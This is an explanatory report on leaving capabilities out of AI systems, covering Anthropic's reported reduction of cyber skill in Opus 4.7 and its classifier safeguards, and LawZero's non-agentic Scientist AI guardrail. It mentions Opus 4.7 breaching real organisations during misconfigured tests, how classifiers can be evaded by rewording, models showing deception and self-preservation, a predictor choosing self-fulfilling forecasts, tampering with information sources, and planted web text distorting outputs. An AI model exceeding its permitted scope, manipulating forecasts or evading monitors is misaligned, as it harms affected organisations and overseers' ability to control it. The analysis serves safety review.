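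Some evidence suggests that the reduction had a real effect. The Decoder reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in software projects, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. Better programmers usually find more flaws, so one might have expected the CyberGym score to rise too, and it didn't. But the partial Firefox score rose by half or more, whichever figure is right. The reduction may have affected the skill that CyberGym measures but not the ones that matter for Firefox. It is just as possible that the reduction did very little and the CyberGym score stayed flat for some other reason.

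The comparison with Mythos Preview is even less informative, because Mythos Preview is the stronger model generally and Opus 4.7 would have been behind it on cyber tests without any reduction. Anthropic mentioned its experiment just after saying that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, so readers might attribute the gap to the experiment.

To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the model that differ only in this change, then test both on cyber tasks and ordinary programming with the safeguards switched off. Suppose the unchanged copy scored 82% on CyberGym and 65% on a coding test, and the changed copy scored 73% and 64%. The cyber score would have fallen by nine points and the coding score by one, so "differentially" would be a fair description. If both scores had fallen by nine points, the description would be wrong,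 because the model would have become worse overall.

A careful tester would also give both copies extra training in hacking. If the gap between them closed after a few hours, the reduced copy had probably kept most of the skill.

Training a large model twice is expensive, so it is reasonable not to do it routinely. If the change came late in training, Anthropic could reduce the expense by starting both copies from the same saved point and repeating only the last stage. It could also run the comparison on a smaller model, although the result might not carry over to a larger one. The announcement mentions no comparison of this kind. Outsiders can't run it because they have neither the model's parameters nor its training data, whereas anyone could download Evo 2 and repeat its developers' tests.

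### Blocking a request and lacking the skill

Unlike the reduction, the safeguards have published results. Anthropic uses classifiers that read signals inside the model as it works and sort cyber requests into three groups. The classifiers block nearly always harmful work, such as developing computer worms, and high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits. They allow usually harmless work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

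The Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, contains scores for both models with and without this blocking:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, no safeguards | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| CyberGym, with safeguards | 7.1% | 1.0% | not given |
| Firefox 147, full exploit, no safeguards | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit, with safeguards | 0% | 0% | not given |

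Safeguards cut the number of CyberGym tasks Opus 4.7 solved from about 1,100 to about 107. That drop of 66 percentage points makes any effect of the training change hard to see. Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7, but an ordinary user could get less hacking help from it on this test because its blocking was stricter. A reviewer who looked only at the scores with safeguards would think Opus 4.8 was less capable.

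Blocking a skill and removing it have different effects once the block no longer applies. Suppose a bank's security tester gets an exemption, a criminal finds a wording that the classifiers miss, and a spy steals a copy of the model. All three would have a model that solves 73% of the tasks. If Anthropic had removed the skill instead, none of them would have it until someone trained it back in.

That is a strong argument for reducing the capability, but companies need people like the bank's tester to find flaws before criminals do, and a model without the skill can't help them. Anthropic can exempt a tester from a classifier, but it can't restore a skill that the model never learned. Classifiers are also quicker to correct, because Anthropic can adjust them without retraining the model. Blocking is probably more practical for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, though a reviewer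 then has to ask how well it works and who is exempt.

Headlines blur this distinction as well. Dawn covered Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 under the headline *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. According to the article, Fable 5 refuses cyber requests and passes them to Opus 4.8 to answer. A reviewer who read only the headline would think the model lacked the skill.

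### A limit for one model

Anthropic never presented the reduction as lasting. It described the reduction as something it had tried while training one model, and in the same paragraph stated its "eventual goal of a broad release of Mythos-class models". This case differs from Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause training because the company made no promise about later versions and so broke none.

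Anthropic limited later models in a different way. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI on a personal weblog, quotes the company's statement that it had "intentionally avoided training" Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. This is a proper non-goal because Anthropic could have trained the models on these tasks and said it had chosen not to.

It is also a clear example of a non-goal in Ubl's weaker sense, because the capability improved anyway. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by almost six points on CyberGym and produced 22 working Firefox exploits, compared with Opus 4.7's three. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for the skills that go into a complete attack, it scored 5.45 to Opus 4.7's 3.66. By July, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic attributed any cyber skill to general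 improvement, as the model had no specific training for it.

Anthropic changed the safeguards with each release. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Users could have Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still blocked penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points) and writing exploits. Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, which is presumably why Anthropic relaxed the blocking. If so, leaving a skill out has a practical benefit, because the developer can refuse fewer legitimate requests.

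In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with what it called the "strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". Less than five months earlier, it had reported trying to reduce those capabilities in Opus 4.7. A reviewer who had treated the April statement as company policy, rather than as a fact about a single product, would have been badly out of date.

Reducing one capability did not make Opus 4.7 harmless. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Opus 4.7 was among the models that had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

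### Filtering dangerous text before training

There is better evidence for data exclusion in language models, though Anthropic didn't say whether it used this method. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it for knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered the training text for some of them. The models were otherwise alike, and the Opus 4.7 announcement has no such comparison.

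The filtered models did far worse on questions about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times better than existing methods for suppressing knowledge after training.

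This matters most for open models such as Evo 2, whose excluded ability people partly recovered. The *Deep Ignorance* result is encouraging, but it has limits of its own:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in front of them, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes what a model remembers and leaves its ability to read.
- A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. A larger one might piece together more of the missing knowledge from what remains.
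- The tests used questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Nobody checked whether the models could help a person in a laboratory, for obvious reasons.
- Resistance to 300 million tokens says little about an attacker who has much more text, or better text.

OpenAI used a similar filter for two open-weight models it released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to their model card, OpenAI filtered harmful material from the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It then trained the larger model further in biology and hacking to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "high" capability in either field.

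That is a useful test of the modified model, but weaker evidence of the filter's effect. The model may have stayed below the threshold because of the missing text, or because it wasn't capable enough to reach it anyway. Distinguishing the two would require an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. A filter aimed mainly at biology explains even less of the hacking result.

### Why finding flaws is hard to separate from programming

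Both filtering examples concern biology, and there is good reason to expect filtering to work less well in computer security. Suppose a hospital's booking program reserves space for 50 letters of a patient's name and never checks the length. A longer name will spill over into whatever the program has stored next to it. A programmer who wants to fix this flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to notice it first.

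No filter could remove that observation without also removing a lot of ordinary programming. Even if a developer deleted every hacking manual from the training data, the model would still learn from textbooks how a computer stores a name, and from millions of bug reports what happens when a program skips a check. The model also doesn't need to remember the hospital's program, because the user supplies the code. This is the same as the first limit of *Deep Ignorance*, but in security work it is the normal situation.

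Weakening the skill could also do harm. A model that can't detect the problem with the 50 letters may write the same mistake into another hospital's program, and people now use these models to write a lot of software.

Exploiting a flaw seems easier to separate from general programming skill than finding one. An attacker who has noticed the missing check still has to work out what to write into the neighbouring memory and how to get past the computer's defences, which most programmers never do. The scores are consistent with this. Opus 4.8 was only about four points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but it produced a full Firefox exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 5 showed the same pattern relative to Mythos 5. A developer that wants to limit a model's cyber capabilities would probably do best to concentrate on exploitation. Even there the separation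 isn't secure, because Opus 4.8 improved considerably on its predecessor with no cyber training.

A model's general skill can make up for a missing ability in unexpected ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a test in which the model had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing that the testers gave it no way to view. Opus 5 wrote a program to extract the shapes from the raw image data and reconstructed the part. The test did not involve security, but it suggests that relying on a gap in a capable model's abilities is risky.

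A narrow exclusion is more plausible when the capability depends on facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as the genome of a virus or many of the practical details of laboratory work that people learn by trial and error. It also helps if the material is easy to recognise, as it was for Evo 2's developers, and if few ordinary users need it. Hacking fits these conditions poorly. Much of it follows from knowing how programs work, the relevant text is mixed in with ordinary advice on writing software, and every company with a website has some use for the skill.

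Before giving credit for an exclusion in a general-purpose model, a reviewer could ask whether a bright person who had read everything else in the training data could work out the missing part alone. Such a person could not work out the sequence of an influenza virus, but a second-year computing student could probably work out the booking program in an afternoon.

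## LawZero: an AI project defined by leaving out agency

Anthropic tried to weaken one skill in Opus 4.7 while improving the rest of the model. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to leave out agency, which is broader than a single skill. It is trying to build an AI system that understands the world very well but doesn't pursue goals in it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, announced LawZero on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. In *Introducing LawZero*, he explained that he was responding to signs of deception, hacking and self-preservation in the most advanced models. LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. It calls its planned system Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist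 who explains events without wanting a particular outcome.

### What LawZero means by agency

The project's founding paper is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It breaks agency down into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, has none, however intelligent they are.
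- **Goal-directedness** means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to pose the danger they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. LawZero keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and tries to eliminate goals altogether. It restricts both actions and goals in case one restriction fails.

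Small choices in training can decide whether a system has a goal in this sense. A program that labels photos has no goal if it is trained only on how probable it made the right label, but it has a preference if its developers give one label twice the weight of another. By the same standard, most chatbots are goal-directed, because developers train them to give answers that people like.

The non-goal is therefore a system that has goals of its own and acts on the world to achieve them. LawZero's AI may still predict what other agents will do, or what would happen if somebody took a certain action. Agency is a real non-goal, since the leading AI companies are all building agents and LawZero's researchers could do the same. Excluding it is closer to a software architect's ban than to a non-goal in Ubl's weaker sense, because LawZero would count agency that appeared by accident as a failure.

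### How the design would work

Scientist AI starts with a world model, which generates theories to explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda adds length without explaining the data any better.

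The system also has to learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims, so LawZero's approach is to label the data first. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The training data records that the company made the statement on a certain date, but leaves open whether it is true.

A second component, the inference machine, answers questions. It takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories:

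P(answer | question) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital is about to restart a server to install a software patch, and Scientist AI has to estimate the risk of harm. It gives a 90% weight to the theory that nobody uses the server at night, which would make the risk 1%, and a 10% weight to the theory that the server still runs some patient alarms, which would make the risk 60%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 7%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report 1%.

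This is how Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail, a check on another system's actions. If the hospital blocks any action with a risk above 5%, the restart has to wait until a person finds out what the server does.

### The argument for leaving agency out

Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to how developers train current models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own ends, and developers then reward it for answers that people approve of. Either step could give it goals that nobody specified. Some subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so even a harmless-looking goal could bring the system into conflict with people. Leaving goals out means developers don't have to get them exactly right.

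*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's main protection, a property it calls consequence invariance. The developers train the question-answering part, now called the Predictor, on a fixed set of data. They never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers cause in the world. They argue that nothing in training therefore favors a Predictor that manipulates people.

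They support this with a mathematical bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share that would be dangerous among randomly initialised Predictors that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

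The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. The researchers think *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and that *C* is limited because nothing in training rewards harm. These are good reasons, but they don't measure either number. The researchers also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which an auditor reading its explanations would miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the approach an architectural "safety bet", which still seems fair.

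### Putting the agency back

The most obvious objection is that other people can add the agency that LawZero leaves out. Suppose someone writes a short program that queries Scientist AI about what a skilled trader would do next to make the most money from an account. The program places the trade, adds the result to the next query and repeats the process. Scientist AI only answers questions, but the combined system has a goal, a memory and a way to act.

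The argument is older than LawZero. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tool AI", which would work out a plan and show it to the user, much as Google Maps suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. The user can then check the plan before acting on it, which isn't possible when a program automatically carries out every suggestion.

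Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and described almost exactly this kind of loop. They also warned that plans with a high chance of success may bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, because an honest answer about how to achieve something could include ways to avoid being stopped. They proposed having a second copy of Scientist AI judge each question and answer and withhold the risky ones. They added that no technical measure is enough without laws and treaties.

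This reply works as long as LawZero runs the system on its own servers. Someone who downloads the system could leave out the second copy, as users of Evo 2 can train it on the viruses left out of its training data. The objection therefore shows that Scientist AI can become part of an agent, but Bengio and colleagues no longer need to claim otherwise. Their 2026 argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, and they list misuse and the safety of agents built around the Predictor as outside the argument's scope. A goal that a user types into a program is at least easier to find than one that a model acquired in training.

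### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world, because people act on its predictions. Suppose Scientist AI forecasts whether a bank will fail this week. If it publishes a figure of 5%, few customers withdraw their money and the true chance stays at 5%. If it publishes 90%, customers rush to withdraw and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system with a hidden preference could choose the one it liked without being less accurate.

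In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the AI about an imaginary world in which nobody sees its answer. That question has a single correct answer, but it may not be the one the bank's customers need. In the 2026 paper, separate software chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts, using written criteria that an auditor can inspect. Somebody still decides whether the bank gets the 5% or the 90% forecast, but other people can read the rule and object to it.

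### Competition from agents

A system that only advises may lose customers to one that does the work. Gwern Branwen made this case against tool AI in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would be more useful to customers and would also learn better, because they can choose what to look at and what to try.

Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that a safer way to get AI's benefits will make an agreement easier. Bengio is also calling for a slowdown in AI development, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

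The guardrail is a more practical answer, since a company that insists on using agents could still use Scientist AI to check them. The IETF had nothing comparable to offer when others built wiretapping systems without its involvement. But TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. It would therefore have to be trained on the same scale as the leading commercial models, and $30 million is far too little for that. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the rest, so it may end up depending on the companies whose approach it rejects.

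### Research that needs experiments

Scientists read, but they also run experiments. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a drug died more often than those who didn't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it mainly to the sickest patients. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, more records of the same kind won't settle the question, but a trial that assigns the drug at random could.

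In *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor argues that finding the correct causes requires either taking actions or making assumptions. Another answers that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. A reply to this is that such a system would only index what humans already know.

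Bengio and colleagues write that Scientist AI can suggest experiments for people to carry out. It would favour those with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. An experiment that is certain to distinguish between two equally likely theories gains one bit of information, but it gains nothing if both theories predict the same result. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data for a later version.

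This seems enough for a drug trial, where the experiment takes years and a day's delay for human approval hardly matters. It works less well for tasks such as debugging software, which involves hundreds of quick attempts. Favouring informative experiments is also a kind of preference. The researchers recognise that a system might try to tamper with its sources of information, so they would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have the guardrail check each proposal.

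### A checklist for reviewers

"Non-agentic" is too general a word for a reviewer to verify. LawZero's papers contain more specific conditions, which a reviewer could apply to any project that makes a similar claim:

| What to examine | Condition | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Nobody trains or selects a model according to what its answers caused | The training objective, and the rule for choosing which version to release |
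| Memory | Each question starts afresh, and the same question gets the same answer | A test that repeats a question after many others, and a list of what the surrounding software stores |
| Tools | The model only returns probabilities, and separate code performs any action | The code, and a list of everything it can reach |
| Deployment | A guardrail checks each answer, and the developer limits who may build on the model | The terms of access, the guardrail's threshold, and tests of how often it fails |

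The release rule is easy to overlook. A company that tested two versions of Scientist AI with customers and kept the one the customers preferred would be selecting a model for its effects on people, even if training never used a reward.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses Scientist AI to forecast drug shortages. Its training data is several months old, so the pharmacist asks the developers to add web browsing. They could instead have a program download pages from a fixed list of regulators and manufacturers every morning and add them to the pharmacist's questions, labelled with their source. Scientist AI would not choose which pages to read, and little on the checklist would change.

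The pharmacist probably wants something more flexible, in which Scientist AI identifies the most informative page, a program opens it, and the process repeats until the forecast is good enough. A reviewer could go through the checklist again:

- **Training rewards:** The condition holds unless the developers later use the outcomes to choose between models, for instance by keeping the version that led to the fewest shortages.
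- **Memory:** The program has to keep notes from one page to the next. It should delete them once it has answered the question.
- **Tools:** Opening a page sends the requested address to whoever runs the site, and McCann's agent leaked private records in exactly this way. The program should take its addresses from an approved list, and never log in or submit a form.
- **Deployment:** Someone could plant text on a page to distort the forecast. Labelling it as a claim should help, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such attacks. If many pharmacists order early because of a forecast, they may also cause the shortage it predicted.

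The reviewer could approve the morning download and treat the flexible version as a new system that needs its own assessment. The developers might then publish this limit:

> Scientist AI does not choose which web pages to open. A separate program downloads the pages on our published list once a day. We will reconsider this if an independent team shows that planted text cannot push a forecast across the guardrail's threshold.

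LawZero would probably allow the flexible version. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions searching and using tools as jobs for separate, auditable code behind a guardrail. The reviewer would then mainly need to examine that code and the guardrail, because the exclusion applies only to the Predictor.

### What LawZero has produced, and how its limits have moved

Most of LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is still theoretical. LawZero released the safety argument in July 2026, but specified only requirements for labelling the training data, not a finished method. Later that month, it accepted computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate "core components" of the system (LawZero, 2026).

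The research page of LawZero's website lists the founding paper, a non-technical overview and one set of experiments, none of which describes a working Scientist AI. The experiments used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often identified it with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a similar ability might help a model notice that it is in training. This finding is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiments don't test LawZero's alternative.

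Outsiders can therefore check LawZero's reasoning but not whether a real system meets its conditions. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals, but until LawZero trains a system and lets others test it, reviewers have little more than a detailed statement of intent.

The central exclusion has stayed the same since 2025, although LawZero now describes it more narrowly. The founding paper presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents, but also as a possible check on them or the basis of a safer one. In 2026 the researchers wrote that separate software would supply any agency the system needs. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewing Bengio, said Bengio thinks agents built this way might be more capable than current ones. A LawZero product that browses the web could surprise someone who remembers only the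 phrase "non-agentic AI", although LawZero hasn't broken a promise.

The founding paper proposes using Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can design a reliably safe superintelligent agent. This comes close to a condition for revisiting the decision to leave out agency, but the paper doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

A more immediate problem is that LawZero's first guardrail may not meet the project's own standard of leaving out agency. The short-term plan in the founding paper is to adapt an existing language model, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to imitate people could carry over human-like agency. Only the long-term plan, to train a new system from scratch, is meant to avoid this. A company that buys a guardrail from LawZero should ask whether it was adapted from an existing model or trained from scratch.
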